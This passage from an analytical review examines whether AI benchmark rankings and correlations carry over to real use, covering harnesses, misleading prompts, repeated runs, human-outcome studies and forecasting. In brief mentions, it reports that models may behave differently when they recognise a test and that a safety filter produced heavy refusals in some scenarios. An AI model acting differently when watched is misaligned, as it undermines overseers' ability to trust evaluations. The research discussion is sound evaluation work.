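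Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared harnesses, which they call scaffolds, across several models. They ran nine models 21,730 times in total on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. On a set of web tasks called Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. This is a model-specific shift, so switching harnesses could change which model works best for a company.

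Other differences mostly went the same way for every model. Harnesses built for one benchmark beat a general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. If the gains were similar in size across models, they would leave the correlations unchanged. Nine models are too few to check this, and most of the benchmarks had only one harness.

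Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger version of this dataset, with almost 30,000 runs and 54 model configurations. They split the log-odds of solving a task into parts:

**log-odds of success = average + task + model + harness + (task and model) + (task and harness) + (model and harness)**

Each bracket stands for whatever a particular pairing adds. The harness part raises or lowers all models equally, so it can't change their order when they all use the same harnesses. The model-and-harness part can. Writing V for the variance of each part, the reliability of a ranking of models is

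**V(model) / [V(model) + V(task and model)/t + V(model and harness)/h + V(rest)/(t × h)]**

where t is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks two of the error terms but leaves the model-and-harness term untouched. On Online Mind2Web, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. On none of the nine benchmarks would it add more than about 0.10.

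The researchers also estimated how closely two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the ranking of the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.85 on the benchmark about reproducing papers but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web. The lower figure implies that the effects of pairing a particular model with a particular harness vary five or six times as much as the models' general levels on that benchmark. The 0.15 estimate is very rough, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58, because the data include only two harnesses and 13 models for those tasks.

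Rankings of complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and harness, were much more reliable, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Someone who buys a finished product can therefore trust such a ranking more than someone who builds new software around the model can.

The choice of harness also affected which tasks the models solved. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that, once overall differences are removed, task success varies more with the harness than with the model. This is uniform DIF, and their statistical model could not have detected changed loadings because it gives every task the same discrimination. The study had up to 34 model configurations per benchmark, enough for some evidence about rankings, but it didn't compare the correlations between benchmarks under different harnesses.

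### Long conversations

Benchmark questions usually stand alone, while a user's question may follow several earlier messages. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed simulated conversations before benchmark questions without changing the questions. Each simulated user had a first language, a level of education, an assertive or hesitant tone and sometimes an insurance status.

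Researchers tested nine or ten models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral (their paper gives both numbers) on 100 medical questions from HealthBench and 100 prompts from StrongReject, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests. The share of originally correct responses that became incorrect ranged from 2.5% to 12.5% on StrongReject and exceeded 17% in some cases on HealthBench.

Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their answers vary from run to run. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 10% of its correct answers will turn into wrong ones when someone asks again. A fair estimate of the effect of conversation would subtract the rate at which this happens when the same question is simply repeated. Kondrup and colleagues also can't tell whether the length of the conversation or the user's apparent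 background caused the losses. With about ten models, the experiment provides evidence about average performance at most.

Longer histories may reduce performance more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, cites a study in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but less than 10% of the same tasks when these were part of a longer history. The agents still had the information they needed, but they mostly lost track of the goal and repeated unproductive steps.

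Average success can fall without the correlations changing. But when nearly all models fail, their scores can't differ much, and the correlations with other benchmarks will weaken. Long tasks could also form their own group factor if some models handle long histories much better than others, and a suite of short questions would not reveal it.

### Unclear and misleading input

The second half of *StabilityBench* tests what happens when a user misleads or distracts a model. The researchers added four kinds of "bait" to questions from HealthBench, StrongReject and two mathematics benchmarks:

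- a wrong answer that the user proposes after asking the question
- a false statement about the problem, placed before the question
- the follow-up "Are you sure?"
- related information that doesn't help to answer the question

In every model family, more than 15% of originally correct answers became wrong in some cases, and this happened with all four kinds of bait. The effects also depended on the benchmark. Unhelpful information was the most damaging bait on HealthBench, at 27.2%, while on StrongReject only the wrong answer and the false statement caused losses above 10%. The largest Mistral model was less stable than the smaller ones.

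Effects that vary by both model and task are more worrying than a uniform loss because they can alter correlations, but the evidence for them is thin. One of the mathematics benchmarks has only 15 problems, so a single answer changes a score by almost seven percentage points. In an automated check, at least 93% of the altered questions preserved the original task on three benchmarks, but only 35% did on StrongReject, partly because the checking model refused to handle harmful prompts. Kondrup and colleagues did not calculate correlations between benchmarks, and ten models would have been too few for a useful comparison.

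Ordinary differences in wording seem to matter less for rankings. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. On average, models gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. To imitate varied users, they created 1,000 versions of each benchmark, picking each question's wording at random from the original and its paraphrases.

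Most models scored lower on these versions than on the original, including 28 of the 34 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. But the models' ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark. The correlations between benchmarks probably changed little too, although Lunardi and colleagues did not calculate them.

Only this experiment included enough models to say much about correlations, and it suggests that they hold when questions are reworded. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, which is no better than guessing, to 87%, and rankings over such a wide range are hard to change. Also, a clear question is still clear when paraphrased, whereas many real requests leave out something important.

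### A different mix of tasks

A benchmark score and a result from live use can have the same name and cover different work. Suppose that a coding benchmark consists entirely of writing code, while users ask for code half the time and for explanations the other half. Across models, mathematics correlates at 0.9 with writing code and at 0.5 with explaining it, and the two coding skills correlate at 0.6 with each other. If all three scores have the same spread, mathematics will correlate with the users' mix at

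**(0.9 + 0.5) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78**

The correlation between "mathematics" and "coding" has fallen from 0.90 to 0.78 because the coding column now measures a different mix of coding work. The models and the relationships between individual skills have not changed. An analyst who recorded the two kinds of coding work separately could reweight them and recover the original correlation.

Hardy and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the mix of tasks matters for agents. For the same total number of tasks, a general ranking of models had a projected reliability of about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when they were spread over nine. Under their formula, these figures imply that models differ about as much in their advantages on particular benchmarks as in their general level. Two agent benchmarks would then correlate at only about 0.5, even with unlimited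 tasks in each. That is well below the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's leaderboard data, although the two figures come from different scales and sets of models.

General ability still matters to some extent in these data. An estimate of each model's general ability, adjusted for tasks and harnesses, agreed with its rank on four other agent benchmarks at an average τ of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the nine scores. But three of the four comparisons include only six or seven models, and two of the four benchmarks are closely related to ones in the original data. All the results also come from tests, so they show how much the choice of test matters but not whether correlations change in deployment.

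### Repeated runs

Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, but a company that automates refunds needs the system to work every time. Two models with the same average can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. A model that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest passes 70% of tasks five times in a row. A model with a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt does so on only about 17% of them (0.7⁵). A measure that requires five successes also depends on consistency, so it may correlate differently with other skills than the average does.

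A faulty test can also make agents appear inconsistent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined step-by-step records from τ-bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to underestimate by nearly 50% the rate at which leading agents succeeded five times out of five. Such a correction changes the measured level of performance on one benchmark, but it would affect correlations only if the faulty tasks affected some models more than others.

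Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured models' attitudes to risk across repeated runs and irrelevant changes to the prompt. These attitudes are not abilities, but the design would also suit a study of abilities. A model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and a guaranteed payment, which takes eleven values from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers asked about each payment 50 times and estimated the amount at which the model is indifferent between the two options. A model that chooses only by average payoff should switch from the gamble to the guaranteed payment at about 10 tokens.

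They then varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options and whether the model saw all the payments together. They also tried 68 changes to the text of the prompt. The table gives some results, in tokens, for four recent models. Higher figures mean less stability.

| Model | Variation over repeated runs (standard deviation) | Effect of option order | Effect of showing payments together or separately | Effect of answer format |
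|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 is the least stable model by these figures, although the paper's text describes it as more stable than the others. In a separate comparison of fifteen OpenAI models, instability mostly declined from one generation to the next. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models more often calculate the average payoff and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. In support of this, older models came closer to the calculated answer when they saw all the payments at once or wrote out their reasoning.

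### From simple gambles to realistic decisions

Models that were stable in the token game didn't always behave the same way elsewhere. When the researchers replaced tokens with dollars and raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting a guaranteed payment about 8% below the gamble's average. Claude Sonnet 5 went from accepting 10% below the average to accepting 24% below. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout.

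The researchers also wrote thirteen realistic scenarios, including choosing crops, investing a pension fund and deciding how much independence to give an AI system. The scenarios differ in their numbers as well as their subjects, so the researchers first measured how each model responds to gambles without a story. They could then estimate how much the story itself changed the model's choices.

Across these scenarios and eight versions of the token game, the story clearly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro only in the pension example. It made Claude Opus 5 more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios but hardly affected it in the token games. Older models were often more sensitive too. The story affected GPT-4o in 10 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13.

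How well the simple test predicts the realistic one therefore depends on the model. This resembles the third row of the first table, where each model shifts by its own amount on only some tasks. Nine models are too few to estimate how this affects correlations, and even the realistic scenarios were written questions with no consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that models' answers to hypothetical questions may not predict what agents do when they can act, partly because models may act differently when they recognise a test.

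### Differences in how providers serve a model

The same model name can refer to different systems. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same API endpoint. Services that route requests to several providers may also use versions with different numerical precision under one name. One row of a score matrix could then contain results from two systems. Kapoor and colleagues reported these as practical obstacles but did not measure their effect on scores.

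A product's maker often chooses the reasoning effort for the user. One study compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning for four models, using several benchmarks and harnesses. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. A setting that helps on only some combinations of model and benchmark could change the correlations between benchmark scores, but four models are too few to tell whether it does.

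Time limits can have a similar effect. According to Kirgis and colleagues, small differences in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy when a limit cuts off an agent's work. A slow but capable model would then lose accuracy mainly on long tasks.

Safety filters are another part of the service that can affect scores. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many requests, which they attribute to a safety filter. It refused 70% of requests in scenarios about AI systems and 33% in those about human affairs, while Claude Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests with the same prompts. In the scenario about an AI's independence, the refusal rate was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option did. If a benchmark counted refusals as failures, a filter could sharply lower a model's score on some subjects with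 no change in the model's abilities.

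## What comparisons of benchmarks with results in use show

No published study appears to have tested the groupings directly, by measuring several outcomes in deployment across many models and checking whether they correlate in the same way as benchmark scores. Existing studies test parts of the question, such as whether a benchmark score predicts one outcome, or whether success rates fall when people are involved. Some found that benchmarks predict results well, and several of the best-known cases where benchmarks failed to do so involved only a few models.

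### Many outcomes but only four models

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, came closest to a direct test. They compared four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat on 160 benchmarks and on 55 categories of human ratings, including factual questions, coding, reasoning, writing, safety and other kinds of conversation. They paid 2,104 people to compare each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. The comparisons covered 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, and at least three people judged each one.

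Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, which supports using them as a less expensive substitute for human judgement. But ratings for safety, and for prompts meant to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, mostly fell as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering had no clear relation to most benchmarks.

The four models have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and otherwise differ little, so any two skills that improve with size will correlate across them. With only four models, high correlations can also arise by chance. If two scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, and one pair in ten would correlate above 0.8. A common effect of size would make most of the 8,800 correlations positive, which chance alone would not do.

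Schaeffer and colleagues also broke down the table of correlations and found three dimensions, which they interpret as a general ability plus subtler patterns related to safety, context and specialised knowledge. But they compared only four models, which can never give more than three dimensions, and random scores would also give three. Subtracting a benchmark's average makes its four scores add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth.

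They then left out one model at a time and predicted its ratings from its benchmark scores. The predictions were close, but each used about 150 predictors and data from only three other models, and the researchers warn against overinterpreting the result. It is also easy to predict a 34-billion-parameter model's ratings when the other models include smaller and larger versions of it. Predicting the ratings of another developer's model would be a much better test.

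### Benchmarks and users' votes

The public votes on Chatbot Arena cover more models. Maimon and colleagues found that, among 13 of them, a plain average of task scores correlated at about 0.86 with the ratings. *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark of the requests people make to workplace assistants, ranks models in a similar order to Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.74. Its comparisons with Chatbot Arena cover 24 or 31 models. With 24, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.9, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

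*TRUEBench* scores correlate even more closely with two academic tests of difficult questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, at above 0.9. This is a little surprising for a benchmark meant to resemble office work. One possible reason is that benchmarks share features of tests, such as complete instructions and strict scoring. Voters' tastes also differ, and that noise would lower the correlation with Chatbot Arena even if both measured the same abilities.

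Designers can also adjust a benchmark so that it predicts votes better. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reports that these adjusted benchmarks also worked for larger models not used in the adjustment. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), however, argues that tests of intelligence have a limited correlation with preferences, because a model that scores higher on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI does not necessarily rank higher on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). But the same is true of any two measures that correlate below 1, including two that correlate at 0.74.

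### Votes inside a code editor

People visit Chatbot Arena to compare models. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead collected votes from developers as they worked, through a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. As a developer types, the extension shows two suggested completions from different models, in random order, and the developer accepts one with a keystroke or ignores both. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

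Chi and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which

**chance that model i beats model j = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ)**

and β is a model's strength. This is the S-curve of item response theory, with the rival's strength in place of the question's difficulty.

The resulting ranking had correlations of −0.15 to 0.10 with three coding benchmarks, 0.48 with the general Chatbot Arena ranking, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that the coding benchmarks did not help predict which completions developers would accept.

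With ten models, however, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.7, and some comparisons had only eight models in common. The interval for 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9, so even the contrast between benchmarks and votes is uncertain. All ten were among the strongest models of the time, and five had similar strengths in the vote, so range restriction could explain part of the result. In the earlier example, halving the spread reduced a correlation of 0.80 to 0.55, and a sample of ten models is too small to distinguish 0.55 from 0.10.

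The ranking also depends on how the researchers prompted the models. Developers often want code to fill a gap in the middle of a file, and general chat models did this badly, mostly because of formatting. Chi and colleagues let each model write a longer snippet that repeated some of the surrounding code, then used software to remove the overlap. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a gap-filling benchmark from 56.1% to 73.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. In a product without that step, the same models would probably have ranked differently.

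#### Different kinds of coding work

The study also contains some indirect evidence on correlations among abilities, because it splits the votes by type of work. Chi and colleagues compared each pair of models on algorithm design and on work for the front end or back end of an application. For 14 of the 45 pairs, one model's share of the votes differed by more than about 17 percentage points between the two types of work. Between Python and other programming languages, the same was true of only 3 pairs. (The paper counts every pair twice, as 28 and 6 changes out of 90.)

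Skill in Python therefore seems to carry over to other languages better than skill in algorithm design carries over to building applications. Some of the 14 differences will be due to chance. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 260, of which about 46 would concern algorithm design. A share based on 46 votes has a standard error of 7 points. The study doesn't give the correlation across models between the two types of work, which would be more useful here.

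Algorithm design makes up only 18% of the data, while many coding benchmarks consist of problems in the style of competitions or job interviews. This difference in tasks could partly explain the low correlations with benchmarks. Smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, ranked higher on the benchmarks than in the votes. Chi and colleagues suggest that these models were overexposed to competition-style problems.

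### Medical advice through a human user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured whether LLMs helped people make better decisions, whereas a vote records which answer somebody preferred. In their randomised experiment, 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios written by doctors. For each scenario, they chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups could each consult one LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

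The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Their choices of care were no better than the control group's, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

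Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out something important. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not good at picking out the correct ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice people received. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

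On its own, GPT-4o was 16 points better than Llama 3 at choosing the level of care. When people used the models, none of the three groups of users differed detectably from the control group. The outcome seems to have had a much lower loading on the model's medical ability in the factor equation, so the outcome would also have correlated only weakly with other abilities. Three models are too few to confirm this.

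#### Whether tests predicted the failures

Bean and colleagues then compared their results with two kinds of test. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. Across 30 combinations of model and scenario, MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' success. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

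This comparison, mostly across medical topics, shows that a model's MedQA score on a topic such as pneumonia was a poor guide to how well people did with the scenario on that topic. It included only three models, so it can't show whether models that score higher on MedQA are better for users. Some of the scores are also very noisy. For example, only six questions dealt with tinnitus, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 points.

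The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their results were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either every attempt was correct or none was. For each ten-point rise in the simulated patients' success at choosing care, real participants' success rose by only two or three points, and the two groups' success at naming conditions was unrelated. Using simulated users to make a deployment study cheaper is therefore risky, at least with simulations of this kind.

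The experiment used 2024 models, and its participants imagined their symptoms. Newer models may ask better questions. But the fall in success came more from the conversation than from a lack of medical knowledge, so higher scores on knowledge tests alone do not show that the problem is gone.

### Code that maintainers would accept

METR's maintainer reviews, introduced in the first section, concern a different gap. The maintainers judged code by standards that the automated tests leave out, and no user worked with the model to produce the code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

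From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the benchmark's automated tests rose from 51 to 60, but the number that maintainers would also accept barely changed. Most of the gain came from patches that now worked but still had poor code quality. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes rose only from 60 to 63, and the main improvement was in code quality. Passing tests and writing good code may therefore be partly separate abilities, though five models are too few to establish that.

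The study also made the two measures agree more than they otherwise might, because METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as one that maintainers would reject. A model with few passing patches therefore couldn't have a high acceptance rate. The assumption looks reasonable, since maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. But it means that ranking these models by acceptance isn't an independent test of the benchmark's ranking.

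Scores on the automated tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The gap in average scores is much more certain, because it appeared in all three projects and remained when METR counted a patch as accepted if maintainers considered it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

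### Public and hidden tasks

Some researchers look for the same problem without field outcomes, by testing whether a ranking on known tasks holds on new ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition to build agents for industrial maintenance, such as diagnosing faults in chillers and writing work orders. The teams developed their agents on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the best entries on 11 hidden scenarios about other kinds of equipment. The competition had two parts, planning and carrying out a plan.

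| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation of public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In execution, the team with the highest public score fell from 72.73 to 45.45 in the hidden evaluation, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance.

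Tests of 11 scenarios are too small to support that conclusion. The leader fell from solving eight scenarios to solving five. For a team that solves about half of such scenarios, luck can give the score a standard error of as much as 15 points. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, two rounds of this length would correlate at only about 0.3 on average, even if they required identical skills. The 13 teams also had only five different public scores.

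The planning result suggests that rankings can carry over when teams' scores are further apart. Among the 11 teams that competed in both parts, combined scores ranged from 33 to 60 in planning and from 41 to 57 in execution. Some fall in average planning scores was to be expected, because the organisers chose each team's best public entry, and the best of several attempts usually benefits from luck.

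All the teams used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. The competition therefore compared prompts and workflows, and its results are weak evidence of whether one model's lead over another would hold in use. The organisers also recorded one component of the score on a scale from 0 to 1 and everything else on a scale from 0 to 100, so a component that should have counted for 10% had almost no effect. Correcting the error would have swapped first and second place.

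#### A case where rankings held up

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found much more stable rankings. Using eight agent benchmarks, each with results for between 13 and 101 agents, Ndzomga tested whether a new agent's results on some of the tasks predict its rank on the whole benchmark. One method of selecting tasks keeps only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which leaves out about half. With the best method in each comparison, predicted and actual ranks correlated at 0.90 to 0.96, even for agents with an unfamiliar harness and agents released after the researcher had chosen the tasks.

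Predictions of the scores themselves were much less accurate than predictions of the ranking. They explained 90% of the variation in scores under the easiest conditions, but only 65% when the harness was new. On one benchmark of web tasks, they were less accurate than assuming that every agent would get the average score, even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Average scores can therefore shift a lot without changing the ranking much.

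These correlations look higher than they would between separate tests, because the selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark. If the selected tasks and the rest spread the agents equally and correlate with each other at r, then

**correlation of one half with the whole = √((1 + r) / 2)**

A correlation of 0.90 with the whole then implies only 0.62 between the halves, and 0.96 implies 0.84. Both are still far better than the competition's result for execution, possibly in part because these agents ran on many different models, so their abilities varied more than those of teams with a single model.

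### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, use the competition as their main evidence that leaderboards are a poor guide to deployment. They would judge a ranking by its predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between ranks on the original tasks and ranks on new ones. They propose three tests of increasing difficulty:

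- **Held-out scenarios.** Rank the agents on a random part of the benchmark and check the ranking on the rest.
- **Another subject.** Rank them on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and check the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
- **Altered requests.** Rephrase the request, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

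Such a correlation describes a whole set of agents, so it can't by itself put one agent above another. The paper therefore proposes a separate score for each agent:

**score = α × average result − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of results**

Instability is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the three tests. Spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the agent's results on single scenarios. The researchers would choose the weights α, β and γ with which the score best predicts ranks on the new tasks.

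This formula, which its designers describe as provisional, has some problems. It includes results from the new tasks, so it is not a forecast from the benchmark alone. It also gives an agent credit for consistency even when the agent consistently does badly. And if scenarios are marked only as passed or failed, the interquartile range is 1 for any pass rate between 25% and 75% and 0 for any other rate. For example, an agent that passes 74% of scenarios would get the full penalty, while one that passes 20% would get none.

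#### Conditions for being wrong

To their credit, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues list four results that should appear if they are right, and promise to publish their position as refuted if these fail to appear:

1. The correlation between old and new ranks is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.
2. The top three agents drop out of the top five in at least 10% of random splits.
3. Agents with higher averages tend to have less stable results, with a correlation above 0.2.
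4. The top ten by the new score and the top ten by average have a Jaccard overlap below 0.85, where the overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. If two lists of ten agents share nine, their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so replacing one agent is enough to meet the fourth condition. Random error alone can push a correlation below 0.85, as the competition shows. A fairer comparison would use the held-out scenarios as a baseline. If rankings on two random halves of the benchmark correlate at only 0.60, a correlation of 0.55 between rankings on chillers and pumps is little evidence that the change of equipment matters.

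The researchers had not run the experiment when they published the paper in June 2026, but they had registered how they would act on the results of a small pilot. If ranks on the original and held-out scenarios correlate above 0.95 for all three agent designs, they will soften their central claim. Between 0.65 and 0.95 they will go on to the full study, and below 0.65 they will run a smaller one. Even the full study would cover only one family of maintenance benchmarks. They acknowledge having no data that connect their rankings with results in deployment, such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many false alarms it raises.

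#### The supporting studies

Most of the paper's other evidence comes from 14 implementation reports, several of them student projects. In one, an agent solved 84.1% of scenarios about bearings and 42.7% of those about motors. This large difference in average scores doesn't show whether the agents' ranking would change. The paper also gives two explanations for a fall from 80.6% to 48.6%: vague requests in the main text, and the replacement of the agent's tools with text retrieval in a table.

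Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues also suggest measuring agents on about twelve dimensions, including tool use, planning, cost and behaviour over several turns, and treat these as roughly independent. They acknowledge that this independence is untested, and one of their own examples makes it doubtful because a single change improved two measures at once. When a team stopped its agent from calling an unnecessary tool, the share of correct results rose from 13.0% to 30.4% and the hallucination rate fell from 93.5% to 35.6%.

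The paper's most relevant figures come from earlier work on general agents, which found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 among six benchmarks. The data of Hardy and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.5 for agent benchmarks, which falls within this range. Both results suggest that, even before deployment, agents' abilities are less closely related than the abilities measured by question-and-answer tests.

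### How common the gap is

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, make the much broader claim that AI systems with strong benchmark results systematically fail to deliver real-world benefits in education, healthcare, software engineering and law. They attribute this to evaluators measuring what is easy instead of what matters, mistaking immediate success for lasting improvement, and reporting averages that hide failures for particular groups.

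Systems that do well in one evaluation can do poorly on other measures or in other settings. Code generators that scored highly for producing working code introduced security weaknesses in nearly 40% of their solutions. A hospital system for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's validation, but missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alarms for 18% of patients. In education, systems that helped people finish tasks often did not help them remember the material later or apply it elsewhere.

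But a collection of failures can't show how common failure is, because that requires a sample of deployments that includes successes. The paper refers to 28 cases in one place and 25 in another, and classifies them by the kind of failure they illustrate. Several of the cases also don't involve generative AI. The sepsis system is a conventional prediction model, and so is COMPAS, which estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The evidence supports the claim that in several fields a good benchmark result doesn't guarantee a benefit, but not the claim that benchmarks generally fail to predict one.

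The proposed remedy is more useful than the list of cases. Mondal and Bhardwaj define a system's *utility* as the change in what a person can do:

**utility = capability after using the system − capability before**

Capability here is a list of measures, such as decision quality, knowledge retention and safety, preferably kept separate rather than added up. An analyst could then use each measure as a column in a score matrix of field outcomes. The "before" value can also be what the person could do at the same time without the system. By that definition, utility for naming conditions was negative in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, because the control group did better.

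The other comparisons with people measure the quality of an answer or a patch, mostly at a single moment. In *Copilot Arena*, the median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared. Accepted code still counts as a success if the developer later has to rewrite it. Longer follow-up might lower the correlation with benchmarks, or it might raise it because quick votes are very noisy.

### Averages, rankings and correlations

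The table shows which kind of change each study gives evidence about. "Partly" means that the study has too few models for a firm answer, or that it compares one test with another without measuring results in use.

| Study | What it sets against the benchmark | Average scores | Rankings | Correlations among abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Paid ratings of four models | No | Partly | Partly |
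| *TRUEBench* | Public votes on at least 24 models | No | Yes | No |
| *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* | Human preferences | No | Yes | No |
| *On the Measure of a Model* | Public votes | No | Yes | No |
| Chi and colleagues | Developers' choices among ten models | No | Partly | Partly |
| Bean and colleagues | Decisions by people using three models | Yes | Partly | No |
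| METR | Maintainers' reviews of five models' code | Yes | Partly | No |
| Patel, Shyalika and colleagues | Hidden tasks, with one model and many workflows | Partly | Partly | No |
| Ndzomga | The full version of the same benchmark | Partly | Partly | No |
| Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues | Other tests, from earlier studies | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Mondal and Bhardwaj | Published cases of failure | Yes | No | No |

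## What a changed structure does to capability forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress rely on the same correlations. To predict when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work, forecasters usually first predict a capability factor from the date or from the amount of computation developers will use for training. They then use that factor to predict performance on the work.

**factor = starting level + growth × time**

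**performance = intercept + loading × factor**

Forecasters mostly estimate the second equation from test scores. If the intercept or the loading differs in live use, the forecast will be wrong even if the first equation is exactly right.

### Observational scaling laws

*Compute scaling laws* predict performance directly from the computation used in training. They work within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. But a family often has only three to five members, and developers differ in how much capability they get from the same computation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by putting capability factors between computation and performance:

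**capability = efficiency of the family × log(training compute) + constant for the family**

**log-odds of success on a task = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃**

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on three capabilities, α is the task's intercept, and the βs are its loadings. Only the first equation differs between families, so models from every family can be used to estimate the second.

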